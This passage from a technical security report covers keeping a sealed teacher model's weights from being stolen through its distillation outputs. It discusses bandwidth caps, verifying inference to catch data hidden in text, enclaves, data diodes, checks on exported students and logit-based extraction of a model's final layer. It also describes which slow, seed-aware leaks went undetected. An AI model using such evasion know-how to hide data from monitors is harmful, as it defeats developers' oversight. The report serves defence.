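The small job outputs only 16 gigabytes in total, too little to carry even the 125-gigabyte compressed file. If a thief could use a tenth of that output, each job would carry 1.6 gigabytes, and collecting the whole file would take about 78 jobs, or almost 20 years at four jobs a year. This protection depends on the solutions staying short. The 800,000 agent transcripts considered earlier, at 250,000 tokens each, would total 800 gigabytes, and a usable tenth of that would carry most of the compressed file in one job.

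For the labelling job, a usable tenth is 16.7 terabytes a day. The uncompressed teacher could leave in about three hours.

### Checking outputs by running the teacher again

A developer can reduce the usable fraction by checking the model's outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method based on the fact that a model's text should follow from its weights, its prompt and a seed, the number that determines its random choices. One system records every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server runs the same model on a random sample of these records and works out which token the model should have chosen at each position. Someone who hides data in the text has to change some of those choices, and each change shows up as a mismatch.

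The server can't require a perfect match, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the calculations. The difference occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. In the experiments, only about 2% of tokens could change this way. The server estimates how likely it is that rounding explains each mismatch, and flags those where it is an implausible explanation. A thief who avoids detection can send out only as much data as can be hidden within the variation that rounding normally causes.

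Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with up to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest model, an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which slows a theft more than 200-fold. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model through a busy public service would take over 200 days instead of one.

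The reported false-positive rate is inconsistent. It is below $10^{-2}$, or 1%, in the abstract, but $10^{-2}\%$, a hundred times lower, in the introduction. Both are rates per token, so a 5,000-token solution would have about 50 wrongly flagged tokens at the higher rate, while the lower rate would produce about one for every two solutions. Over the text job, that is 10 billion or 100 million false flags. A developer can't investigate each one, and the 2025 work left open how to combine them into a decision.

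Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show what happens with the simplest choice. They made the system raise an alarm at the first token that the 2025 rule rated dangerous. It did so on nearly every harmless series of 250 responses. Their replacement builds up evidence over many responses:

$$M_J = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \left(1 + \lambda_j (A_j - q)\right)$$

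Here $A_j$ is 1 if response $j$ contains a mismatch that rounding doesn't easily explain, and 0 otherwise. The constant $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often harmless responses contain one, and $\lambda_j$ sets how strongly response $j$ counts, based only on earlier responses. On harmless traffic each factor averages at most 1, so the chance that the product ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for a possible error in $q$ limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, however long the monitoring continues. The full method averages seven of these products, each with a different standard for what rounding can explain.

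In the tests, the detector never raised a false alarm. It took about 6 to 14 responses to catch attackers who didn't know the seed. Some attackers who knew the seed and leaked slowly went undetected for all 250 responses, especially on the two models that, like the example teacher, use only part of their network for each token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that four models are too few to show that this design was the cause. The undetected leaks carried at most a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, the text job would leak about 4 gigabytes, far less than the size of even the compressed teacher.

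The table compares the assumed tenth with the 0.5% from 2025.

| Job and usable fraction | 2 terabytes | 250 gigabytes | 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text job, 10% | 450 days | 56 days | 28 days |
| Text job, 0.5% | 25 years | 3 years | 18 months |
| Labelling job, 10% | 3 hours | 22 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Labelling job, 0.5% | 2.4 days | 7 hours | 4 hours |

With checking, the text job is too short for any of these thefts. The experiments didn't test checking on probabilities, but even if it works as well there as it does on text, the labelling job remains unsafe.

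The 0.5% also holds only if the checking server is honest, nobody alters the records, and the attacker can't predict the sample or control the seeds. The method doesn't cover someone who carries a disk out or signals through the timing of messages. Rinberg and colleagues present it mainly as a way to get from Level 3 to Level 4, with Level 5 as a later goal. An attacker who can recruit staff and tamper with hardware may break one of these conditions, so the developer shouldn't treat 25 years as a guarantee.

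### Does it help that the work can wait?

These experiments used chatbot prompts, so applying their results to a sealed teacher requires inference. Most of the differences between the two settings seem to favour the teacher.

A sealed teacher's output is easier to check than a chatbot's, mainly because nobody is waiting for it. Rinberg and colleagues mention that a checking server could hold back traffic and have the model redo any answer that fails. A chatbot's users would notice the delay, but a batch of training text can be held in the enclave for a week. The developer could then check every token instead of a sample, so an attacker would gain nothing by predicting which records the server would choose.

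Checking everything is practical because the server only reads, which Rinberg and colleagues estimate is usually three to five times as fast as writing. At the rates assumed earlier for the example teacher, checking the text job would take about 32 accelerators for 90 days, compared with 130 to write it. Checking the small job would take 12 accelerators about a day.

A sealed teacher also has no customers who might be accomplices. In the thefts that Brown and colleagues model, the attacker opens accounts with a public service and receives the stolen data as ordinary answers. The teacher's text goes to the developer's own training machines, so a thief who has compromised the teacher also needs access to those machines to collect it. This protection disappears if the developer publishes the training text, as NVIDIA plans to do with its Indian-language translations. The developer also chooses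 all the prompts, seeds and settings, whereas a public service may have to accept some of them from strangers.

Batch traffic is also steady, so the developer of a sealed teacher can limit the cable's speed to just above the job's average. A public service needs a limit well above its average to cope with busy hours, which leaves spare capacity that a thief can use at other times. The developer can also cap the total data sent, for example at 16 gigabytes for the small job. Once the total is reached, the hardware closes the line until two people approve a new allowance.

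Checking exposes the weights further, however, because the checking server needs its own copy of the teacher. If the server runs the same software on the same kind of hardware as the teacher, one hidden flaw could compromise both. Using different hardware and software would reduce that risk, but the developer would then have to inspect and maintain two systems. The checking server needs very little outgoing capacity, though, because it only has to report which answers passed.

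Checking is harder to justify for the labelling job. The teacher only reads in that job, so checking all of its work takes as much computation as the job itself, and another 480 accelerators would have to hold the weights. Recorded probabilities also differ slightly between honest runs. The developer could round them coarsely enough that two runs nearly always agree, but this might make the student less accurate, and the job would still send petabytes.

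### Compressing the text before it leaves

A developer can also lower the cap by sending the same text in fewer bytes. Greenblatt proposed placing a weaker model, whose loss the developer could accept, on both sides of the boundary. The two copies make the same predictions about each next token, so the enclave only has to send enough information to correct them. With arithmetic coding, a standard technique, a token the weaker model gave probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits. A token with 50% probability takes 1 bit, and one with 99% takes about 0.014 bits.

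In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how far the answers in real chatbot conversations could be compressed. Mistral-7B, a small open model, compressed them to 18% of their original size. Versions tuned to particular topics, such as medicine or mathematics, compressed them to 9%.

At a tenth of its original size, the text job sends 400 gigabytes, a fifth of the size of the teacher's weights. The draft's assumption holds again, though not by a wide margin, and it fails if the thief can compress the weights to 125 gigabytes. The cable needs to carry only 4.4 gigabytes a day. At that rate, someone who took over the cable completely would need 450 days to send the full weights, or 28 days to send the compressed ones.

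These are the same times as for a thief who uses a tenth of the uncompressed traffic. Data hidden in natural-looking text has to exploit the freedom in the model's choice of words, and Rinberg and colleagues use a standard result that a hidden message can't contain more information than the randomness of the output. Compression removes the predictable part of the text and leaves mostly that randomness, so it turns the assumed tenth into a physical limit, even for a thief who no longer cares about detection. But it does little to reduce what a careful thief can hide, so the developer can't multiply a tenfold reduction from compression by a 200-fold reduction from checking.

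Shortening the text reduces that freedom. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports that when a model was asked to rewrite its maths and coding answers as briefly as possible, the compressed result was about 3% of the original size. At that ratio, the text job would produce 120 gigabytes, slightly less than the compressed teacher. But a student can't learn long reasoning from a summary.

Their most extreme method sends out only yes-or-no answers. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and asks the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus can work out the questions from the prompt, so only its ten answers have to cross the boundary. The answers for 800,000 problems would take up one megabyte. The method closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On most of the easier tests, Haiku did nearly as well when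 it answered its own questions. So the method works least well on hard problems, which are the ones a developer would want a sealed teacher for.

Compression also requires the two copies of the weaker model to produce exactly the same probabilities, or the receiver will decode the wrong text. The rounding differences that complicate checking could make the probabilities differ, so the developer would need matching hardware and software on both sides, or a way to detect and repair errors. None of these methods was designed for stored probabilities. Even if they shrank the labelling job's data a hundredfold, 150 terabytes would remain, 75 times the teacher's size.

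### What still fits through the cable

A low cap on outgoing data protects the weights because they are large, but it doesn't protect small secrets such as a decryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup and needs only its key, which could be sent out in a single worked solution. The stored, encrypted copy of the teacher therefore needs protection from copying even when the running copy has a tight cap. A short description of the teacher's architecture or training methods would also fit under the cap.

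Greenblatt warns that an attacker who controls the servers could also run the teacher for their own purposes instead of stealing the weights. He considers this much less harmful than theft of the weights, but still serious. The usable tenth of the small job, 1.6 gigabytes, could hold 400 million tokens of the teacher's answers to an attacker's questions.

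## Can the students be trained inside the enclave instead?

The labelling job produces 15 petabytes of probabilities, 7,500 times the teacher's size. If the developer trains the student inside the enclave, only the finished student has to leave, as a single 400-gigabyte file a fifth of the teacher's size. However, a training cluster, its software and the people who run it then have to move into the protected zone. As a compromise, the developer can train in a middle zone next to the enclave, or train one mid-sized model inside and use it outside to teach the other students.

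### Exporting the outputs

The simplest arrangement is to keep only the teacher in the enclave and send its outputs to an ordinary training cluster. This is hard to improve on for the small job, because the solutions take up 16 gigabytes, while a student trained inside would take up 400 gigabytes when exported, 25 times as much. One set of solutions can also teach any number of students, but each student trained inside would need its own export.

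The choice is less clear for the text job. Its 4 terabytes of text are the size of ten student files, so training inside sends out less data unless the developer wants ten or more students from the same text. If the developer can compress the text to a tenth of its size, even one student file is as large as the text.

A developer can shrink these exports by first removing reasoning and weaker answers. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt also suggests keeping an agent's intermediate steps inside the enclave, but he warns that later steps may refer back to them, so the enclave would have to store and track them. A student trained inside the enclave can learn from all the reasoning, including long agent transcripts, without any of that text leaving.

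Exporting probabilities works badly because any useful cap would block them. On-policy distillation adds a second problem, since the student's text must enter the enclave and the scores must leave it at every training step. Thiergart and colleagues, who face a similar difficulty with training across several sites, speculate that the sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media. At that rate, a hundred steps of on-policy distillation would take more than three months. The training cluster would either sit idle for most of that time or train on scores for text written by an older version of the student. NVIDIA's correction for late scores covered a lag of only one step.

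### A middle zone beside the enclave

Greenblatt's post describes three data centres. The inner one holds the weights, the intermediate one beside it is for approved researchers, and the outer one passes answers to the outside world. He would limit how much data can leave the inner centre for either of the others, and how much can leave the intermediate centre. He argues that many kinds of research can be done without sending data beyond a local network.

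In the SL5 draft, the part of the SL5 Network outside the weight enclaves could serve as this middle zone. Researchers can work quickly there and can run code that hasn't passed full human review, provided it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. They could also work from another city, because the network can include remote offices. Each link between sites needs at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

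For the text job, the middle zone adds a second barrier. The text passes from the enclave to the middle zone under a cap, and only the finished student goes outside. A thief who hid stolen data in the text would still have to get it out of the middle zone.

The middle zone helps much less with the labelling job. The cap in the draft applies to everything that leaves the enclave, including data sent to the rest of the SL5 Network. A connection fast enough to carry the probabilities would also let a thief move the whole teacher into the middle zone within minutes. The developer would then have to guard the middle zone as closely as the enclave, and could no longer run unreviewed code there, which is what made the zone attractive.

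### Training in the enclave itself

Thiergart and colleagues advise developers to put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, so that the data doesn't use up the capped line's capacity. Distillation from probabilities is one such system. The labelling job produces about 1.9 gigabytes a second, which is a light load for the network inside a data centre. The student can also learn from the probabilities as the teacher produces them, so the developer doesn't have to store all 15 petabytes.

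Students trained inside the enclave can also learn from the teacher's hidden states, which give a fuller signal. If each hidden state has 16,000 numbers at two bytes each, a training step the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra's would produce about 6.3 terabytes, three times the teacher's size. The machines training the student would also need the teacher's output head to use the hidden states. Inside the enclave, the data travels over the local network and the output head stays protected.

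The added cluster isn't very large. Suppose each accelerator performs $10^{15}$ operations a second during training. Training the example student within 90 days then takes

$$\frac{1.8 \times 10^{24}}{10^{15} \times 7.8 \times 10^{6}} \approx 230$$

accelerators, compared with the 480 that do the labelling. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, but this shouldn't be a problem if the developer trained the teacher there, because that took 20 times as many operations.

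If there isn't enough room, the developer could train the student in a second enclave, with guards carrying the probabilities across on encrypted disks. Alternatively, two enclaves could each train a copy of the student on part of the data and occasionally average the results. Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* describes a prototype of this method at Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the American nuclear weapons laboratories. They trained a shared language model by exchanging weights after each round, under a written agreement on weight transfers, while keeping their data to themselves. The laboratories had to protect their data but could share the weights, whereas a developer with a sealed teacher would have to keep the teacher's weights out of the exchange and send only the student's.

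The accelerators that train the student don't need a full copy of the teacher, so training it inside the enclave exposes the weights less than adding 230 labelling accelerators would. But the training accelerators would share a building and a network with machines that do hold copies. At a failure rate of 10% a year, they would also need about six repairs in 90 days, and each repair would bring a new part, and possibly an outside technician, close to the teacher.

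Training inside also makes one kind of theft easier to disguise. Greenblatt considers an attacker who controls the servers and uses them to distil the model into a smaller one that is easier to smuggle out. He thinks this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because it would occupy many accelerators for a long time and only some of them might be connected in a way that suits training. But a developer who trains students inside installs the machines and software this attack needs, and heavy use of them looks normal. The developer would have to approve each training run in advance and account for all the accelerator time, so that an attacker couldn't hide an unapproved run among the approved ones.

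### A mid-sized model that teaches the rest

A developer who wants many students could train one mid-sized model in the enclave, take it out, and use it as the teacher from then on. Suppose this model has 600 billion parameters, with 60 billion active per token, and takes up 600 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Once outside, it can write text, label documents and score students live without any link to the enclave.

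The sealed teacher still has to do one labelling job, which takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and training the mid-sized model takes another $5.4 \times 10^{24}$. After that, the mid-sized model can label 15 trillion tokens in $1.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a third of what the sealed teacher needs. By the third labelling job on new data, the total is about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations, slightly less than the $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ for using the sealed teacher every time. The bigger benefit is security, because the sealed teacher can stay encrypted during all the later jobs.

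The main drawback is that the mid-sized model would predict text less well than the sealed teacher. Given the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues found, a small student may lose little from this, but one that needs to solve very hard problems might lose more. The developer could make up for that loss by exporting a small set of the sealed teacher's own solutions.

The mid-sized model is also a more valuable target than any of its students. A developer could keep it in the SL5 Network, outside the enclave, and let only the students out. The draft allows this for lower-risk models, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour for research, in which the protected model writes high-level plans and less capable models outside the enclave carry them out. But the developer sets the capability threshold above which models need enclave protection, so a company in a hurry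 could set it just above the model it wants to take out of the enclave.

The table compares the four arrangements, using the example models and a 90-day schedule.

| Arrangement | What leaves | How often | What must be added inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export the teacher's outputs | 16 gigabytes for the small job, 4 terabytes for the text job, 15 petabytes for the labelling job | Once per job, or at every training step for live scoring | Only programs that filter or compress the outputs |
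| Train students in a middle zone | The same outputs go to the middle zone, then a 400-gigabyte student goes outside | Outputs per job or per step, students once per release | A training cluster, its code and its staff in the middle zone, with nothing new in the enclave |
| Train students in the enclave | A 400-gigabyte student | Once per release | About 230 accelerators, the training and testing software, and staff to run them |
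| Train a mid-sized teacher in the enclave | A 600-gigabyte model | Once per generation of the sealed teacher | About 700 accelerators for one training run, then nothing for later students |

### What working inside costs research

Researchers would notice the rules on code first. They constantly adjust the mix of data, fix bugs and try new settings when training models, and in the enclave each new version of their code would need testing and a signature. Suppose a project needs 40 changes and each takes three working days to approve. If the changes have to happen one after another, approvals alone take 120 working days, or nearly six months, which is longer than the training run.

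These numbers are illustrative. Thiergart and colleagues say they want to preserve the speed of innovation, but they do not estimate how much their rules would slow it.

A developer can avoid much of the delay by developing the training recipe outside the enclave, with an ordinary teacher and a small student, and bringing in only the final version. A signed program could also let operators change certain settings within fixed limits, so that a new learning rate doesn't need a new approval. Developing the recipe outside works less well when a problem appears only with the sealed teacher or at full scale, because researchers then have to find it inside the enclave.

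Developers would also have to test the student inside the enclave. They normally save many versions of a model during training and try them out, but ten exported versions would total 4 terabytes, twice the teacher's size. So the test questions, the scoring programs and some of the people who interpret the results would have to be inside too.

The staff rules are also demanding. People with the highest clearance are vetted again every 13 months and accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. Even people with lower clearance have to report foreign contacts, limit outside work and give notice of travel. The rooms normally have no windows, and staff can't hold video calls in them. Some good researchers would probably refuse to work this way, and each one who accepts is another person a foreign intelligence service might recruit.

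A middle zone still has most of these burdens, because all of the SL5 Network's equipment and access points sit inside the same kind of secure area, with the same entry rules. The main benefit of the middle zone is that researchers can change their code.

### Disks and one-way links

The student file is too big to send out under a tight daily cap. If the developer sets the cap at the small job's average of 0.18 gigabytes a day, the 400-gigabyte file would take about six years to leave. The draft would instead require moving it out on encrypted disks under guard.

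Model weights have been carried by hand before. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, describes an OpenAI representative arriving at Los Alamos with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the company's o3 model. Van der Weij quotes the passage in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. The owner of a sealed teacher has to carry a file out of a secure site rather than into one, and knowing what else is on the disk is harder than transporting it.

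The student file would leave most of a 30-terabyte disk empty, so a smaller disk would help. It would also help to write the disk on a separate machine that counts every byte. Greenblatt would let only people leave the inner data centre, and guards would search them on the way out. A stolen disk is easier to overlook if disks leave every week, so the developer should export students rarely and treat each export as a special event.

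Another option is a data diode, a network link that can physically carry data in only one direction. A firewall instead relies on rules that an attacker could change by taking over its software. Governments and nuclear power plants use data diodes, and some commercial models cost more than $100,000. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built for about $70 from two fibre-optic converters and a splitter, with the receiving converter's transmit port taped over so that nothing could travel back.

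The receiver can't request missing data again, so reliability is the main difficulty. Story and den Besten tested each configuration of their link by sending one gigabit of random data 10,000 times. In their baseline tests on Linux, nearly all the losses happened because the receiving program read the data too slowly. The fastest configuration without a failure took 1.61 seconds per gigabit and sent 50% extra data for repairing losses.

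At that speed, the 60 terabytes of documents for the labelling job would take nine days to enter the facility, and the student file would take 1.4 hours to leave. The 15 petabytes of probabilities would take about six years. Faster equipment would shorten these times, but commercial suppliers don't publish reliability figures, so a developer would have to test the equipment's reliability itself.

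The fastest program may not be the best choice for an enclave, because it depends on about 890,000 lines of other people's code, all of which the developer would have to review. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, has fewer than 2,000 lines and otherwise needs only Python's standard library. At half a gigabit a second, it completed all 10,000 transfers without sending anything twice, and it would take about 2.3 hours to send the student file. Sending no repair data also keeps the outgoing total close to 400 gigabytes instead of 600, which leaves a thief less spare capacity.

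A data diode controls the direction of the data but not the amount. An incoming link keeps secrets safe only if nothing can leave by another route, but the trained student has to be sent out. An outgoing link prevents attackers from sending commands back through it, but it could carry the whole teacher in about seven hours at the tested speed. The outgoing link therefore needs a counter that closes it after one student file. The developer could also slow the link so that sending the student takes a month. At that speed, the full teacher would take 150 days, although a 125-gigabyte compressed copy would take only nine.

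### Checking the student file

The student file could hide stolen data. A thief who could hide data in a tenth of the file would get 40 gigabytes out with each release, and would need four releases to take the compressed teacher. Releasing students is still far better for the developer than exporting probabilities. But nobody can check a student file by reading it, as they might check a maths solution, because its billions of numbers look random to a person.

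Size is the easiest thing to check. The developer knows how many parameters the student has and how many bits each one takes, so it can calculate the file's correct size in advance and treat any surplus as suspicious. This check would catch the full teacher, which is five times too large, but it could miss a compressed copy hidden among the student's own parameters.

Re-quantisation, which means storing the weights again with fewer bits, reduces that hiding space. If the student works almost as well at 8 bits as at 16, then about half of the original file, 200 gigabytes, is fine detail that the student barely needs, which is more than enough space to hide the compressed teacher. A simple, separate machine could round every weight to 8 bits before release, discarding that detail and anything hidden in it. At 4 bits, the whole file would be 100 gigabytes, too small for the compressed teacher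 even if the thief replaced the student completely.

A thief who expects the rounding can try to hide data in the digits that survive it, although changes that large are more likely to harm the student's answers and show up in tests. Rounding also lowers the student's quality somewhat, and further training outside the enclave works better from the more precise weights. A developer who plans to release the student at 4 bits would therefore want to finish its training inside.

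Reproducible training provides a separate check. If the developer records the data, the code and every random choice, a second set of machines can repeat the training and should arrive at the same weights. Repeating everything would take another 230 accelerators for 90 days and require either the stored probabilities or a second run of the teacher. Repeating only the last 1% would take the same cluster about a day and require 150 terabytes of stored probabilities, which fit on five 30-terabyte disks.

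Checking the end of training makes sense because continued training tends to overwrite hidden data. But weights usually change very little in the final stage, so data hidden before the repeated part could survive. Randomly checking some earlier stages would help, and so would the rounding. Small rounding differences between honest runs are also a problem, because they build up from step to step during training. The developer can force the calculations into a fixed order, which slows them somewhat, or accept small mismatches, which leaves the thief a little room to hide data.

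There is little evidence that any of this would stop a skilled attacker. Rinberg and colleagues tested checks on text, so their 0.5% figure doesn't apply to a file of weights. Neither Greenblatt nor Thiergart and colleagues report a test on an exported model. The draft's data-theft control does require developers to test their own defences against theft, but it doesn't say how often. Before exporting a real student, a developer could have one team hide a harmless file in a practice student and see whether the people doing the checks notice it.

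## What do the teacher's outputs and its students reveal without any break-in?

Even if the enclave's defences all hold, the teacher's outputs and its students still leave the building, and outsiders can learn from both. They could learn something about the weights, though known methods recover only a model's final layer, which holds about 0.2% of the example teacher's weights. They could learn far more about what the teacher can do, because text written to train the developer's students would train a thief's student equally well.

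### Why logits give away a model's width

A model computes its logits by multiplying its hidden state by the output head, which is its final layer:

$$z = W h$$

The hidden state $h$ is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the model's width, and the logits $z$ are a much longer list. In the example teacher, 16,000 numbers determine all 260,000 logits. The logits therefore can't vary freely, and someone who collects enough of these lists of logits can work out $d$.

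Suppose a toy model has a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens, "bus", "train", "tram" and "piano":

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}h_1\\h_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}h_1\\h_2\\h_1+h_2\\h_1-h_2\end{pmatrix}$$

An outsider sees only the logits on the right-hand side. One text gives (2, 1, 3, 1), another gives (1, 3, 4, −2) and a third gives (3, 4, 7, −1). The third list is the sum of the first two, and every later list will also be a weighted sum of those two. The outsider concludes that the width is two. They also learn part of the output head's content, for example that the logit for "tram" is always the sum of those for "bus" and "train".

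Probabilities work almost as well as logits. The only information they lack is a constant added to every logit, and subtracting the average from each list of log-probabilities removes the effect of that constant.

The outsider can recover the output head $W$ only up to a change of coordinates. Doubling the same entry in every hidden state and halving the matching column of $W$, for example, would leave all the logits unchanged, so the outsider couldn't tell the two versions apart from outputs alone.

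### Final layers of commercial models

In 2024, two groups showed that this works on models in commercial use. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested it on six open models and found the width of five of them to within one dimension. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but effectively uses only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its models through the public interface. Customers could see the log-probabilities of a few top tokens and raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. By combining these two features, an outsider could reconstruct the log-probabilities of the remaining tokens.

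Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering the whole final layer of one version would cost under $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated that width at no more than about 4,650. Their best guess was 4,096, because faulty outputs raise the estimate and developers traditionally choose powers of two.

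OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now show only the log-probability of the token the model chose, and no longer let customers adjust scores. Ellis and colleagues still estimated the widths of 32 open models under these limits, with an average error of 23%. They chose prompts that made the next token very hard to predict, then sampled until the same large set of tokens had appeared for every prompt. Timing the responses also gave them rough estimates of depth and total size. The method needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, 50 times the output of the small job.

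Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, studied interfaces that hide all probabilities but let customers adjust scores. They used the rounding of the adjusted scores to recover even the constant that normally can't be recovered from probabilities. In a separate experiment, they extracted a small model's whole output head, up to a change of coordinates, using only the tokens it chose.

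All of these methods require choosing prompts and sending them repeatedly, which no outsider can do with a sealed teacher. A thief would have to work from whatever outputs the developer had already recorded.

### How much of the model this is

The final layer holds a much smaller share of the weights in a big model than in a small one. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) lists widths and vocabulary sizes that can be used to calculate this share. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the final layer has about 26 million weights, or 37% of the model. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, it has about 1 billion, or 1.5%. The share is even lower in the example teacher, and the thief would have only a scrambled version of that layer.

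Removing most of the scrambling is possible in principle. Nearly all current models normalise the hidden state to a fixed length, so their logits lie on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, and fitting that ellipse leaves only a rotation unknown. For the example teacher, with a width of 16,000, the fit would need about 128 million full lists of logits. Finlayson and colleagues extrapolate from small tests that the calculation would take thousands of years on 64 processors for a typical 70-billion-parameter model. The time grows with the sixth power of the width, so the example teacher would take about 55 times longer.

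The layers underneath look much safer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that better methods wouldn't help because the outputs don't contain enough information. In a toy model of width 64, he could change 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one internal matrix without changing any output. This is one independent researcher's result on a very small network and may not hold for a real model, but it is consistent with the fact that no published attack has got further.

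RAND noted that someone with stolen weights also needs to know the model's architecture, which includes its width. The width is therefore of some use to a thief, but it is of little use to someone without the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer.

### What a stored archive of labels would reveal

A thief who stole an archive of the teacher's full probabilities would get everything that the 2024 attacks obtained. About 16,000 token positions would be enough, fewer than in four worked solutions of 5,000 tokens. Their probabilities would take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. A developer who saved the full probabilities for a few documents, perhaps to track down a bug, would therefore in effect have saved the output head to disk.

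Keeping only 256 probabilities per position does a lot to protect the teacher's weights. Each position gives the thief 256 equations for a hidden state of 16,000 unknown numbers. Almost any output head of the right width could satisfy these equations, so simply counting independent lists fails, no matter how many positions the archive contains.

A thief could instead study which tokens' scores tend to rise and fall together. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, used such patterns to approximate Pythia-70M's final layer, using only the order in which the model ranked its tokens. When the rankings included fewer than about 16,000 of the 50,304 tokens, the recovered layer resembled the true one less than a similar model's layer did. They suggest that a provider could safely show as many top tokens as the model's width. By that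 standard, showing 256 of 260,000 tokens is very cautious. But they used tens of thousands of rankings, while the labelling job would record 15 trillion positions, with probabilities as well as order. Nobody has tested what an archive of that size reveals.

Drawing the 256 tokens at random, as Google did for Gemma 3, may be riskier. Many documents begin with the same words, and each document would get a different selection of tokens. A thief could combine these selections into a much fuller list of tokens for each common opening. The developer could prevent this by reusing the same draw whenever an opening repeats.

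Adding noise to the labels is a weak defence. In Khilar's toy model, the correct width was still visible when the noise was as large as the logits, although the recovered layer became less accurate. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that, with Mistral-7B, reordered random noise revealed the width even without the original logits. Noise also makes the labels worse for the student, so recording fewer probabilities is better.

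Two of the methods described earlier would reveal more about the teacher than its labels do. If the developer exports hidden states, as DeepSeek's method would require for a student trained outside, anyone who has one can find the teacher's width by counting the numbers in it. If a student shares its teacher's output head, as in the telecom project, an attack that recovers the public student's final layer also recovers the teacher's. An ordinary student has its own output head, so its logits reveal only its own width.

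### The text teaches a thief's student too

The corpus written for the developer's students would work just as well for someone else's. A thief who has the corpus can train any model on it, whatever the model's vocabulary or design, and no longer needs the teacher.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, compared how much ability different kinds of output pass on. They took a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved 4.0% of a set of school maths problems and trained it until it solved 44.6%. This became the teacher. They then trained students that started from the original model and measured how much of the teacher's advantage each one gained:

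$$R = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{original score}}{\text{teacher's score} - \text{original score}}$$

Students trained on only the teacher's top output scores for the maths problems gained 12% of the advantage, and those trained on its full logits gained 56%. Students trained on the solutions it wrote gained 96%, equivalent to a score of about 43%.

The gap between logits and text is partly due to the experiment's design. The logit students were trained on the teacher's scores for the problems, but not for the steps of its solutions. The labelling job would cover documents with plenty of worked reasoning, so students should learn more from its labels than the 12% result indicates. The teacher and students were also copies of the same small model, and the skill was easy. A rival with a weaker starting model might gain much less from a frontier teacher's solutions.

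Still, the result suggests that protecting the weights conflicts with protecting the outputs. The small job is the safest for the weights because it sends out so little data, but that data is also the easiest to steal and use. The table gives estimates of how long a thief would need to train a copy of the example student in one pass over each corpus, using 230 accelerators at the rate assumed earlier. For the two text corpora, the estimates assume the thief already has a suitable base model.

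| Stolen corpus | Size | Operations | Time on 230 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small job | 16 gigabytes | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 35 minutes |
| Text job | 4 terabytes | 1.2 × 10²³ | 6 days |
| Labelling job | 15 petabytes | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 90 days |

The small job's corpus fits on a memory stick, but the labelling job's archive would need 500 large disks. The thief's student model would also have to use the teacher's vocabulary.

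Theoretical work suggests that probabilities could eventually be enough to copy what a model does. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, arranged logits in large tables, with prompts along one side and possible responses along the other. For a wide range of models, a much simpler table was a good approximation. They could also generate a response to one prompt by combining a model's outputs for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. Their follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), proves that an efficient algorithm can learn any model with this structure. The algorithm is efficient in the mathematical sense, so copying a 2-trillion-parameter model could still be expensive. It also has to choose its own queries, which a thief with a fixed archive can't do.

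### Guarding the corpus

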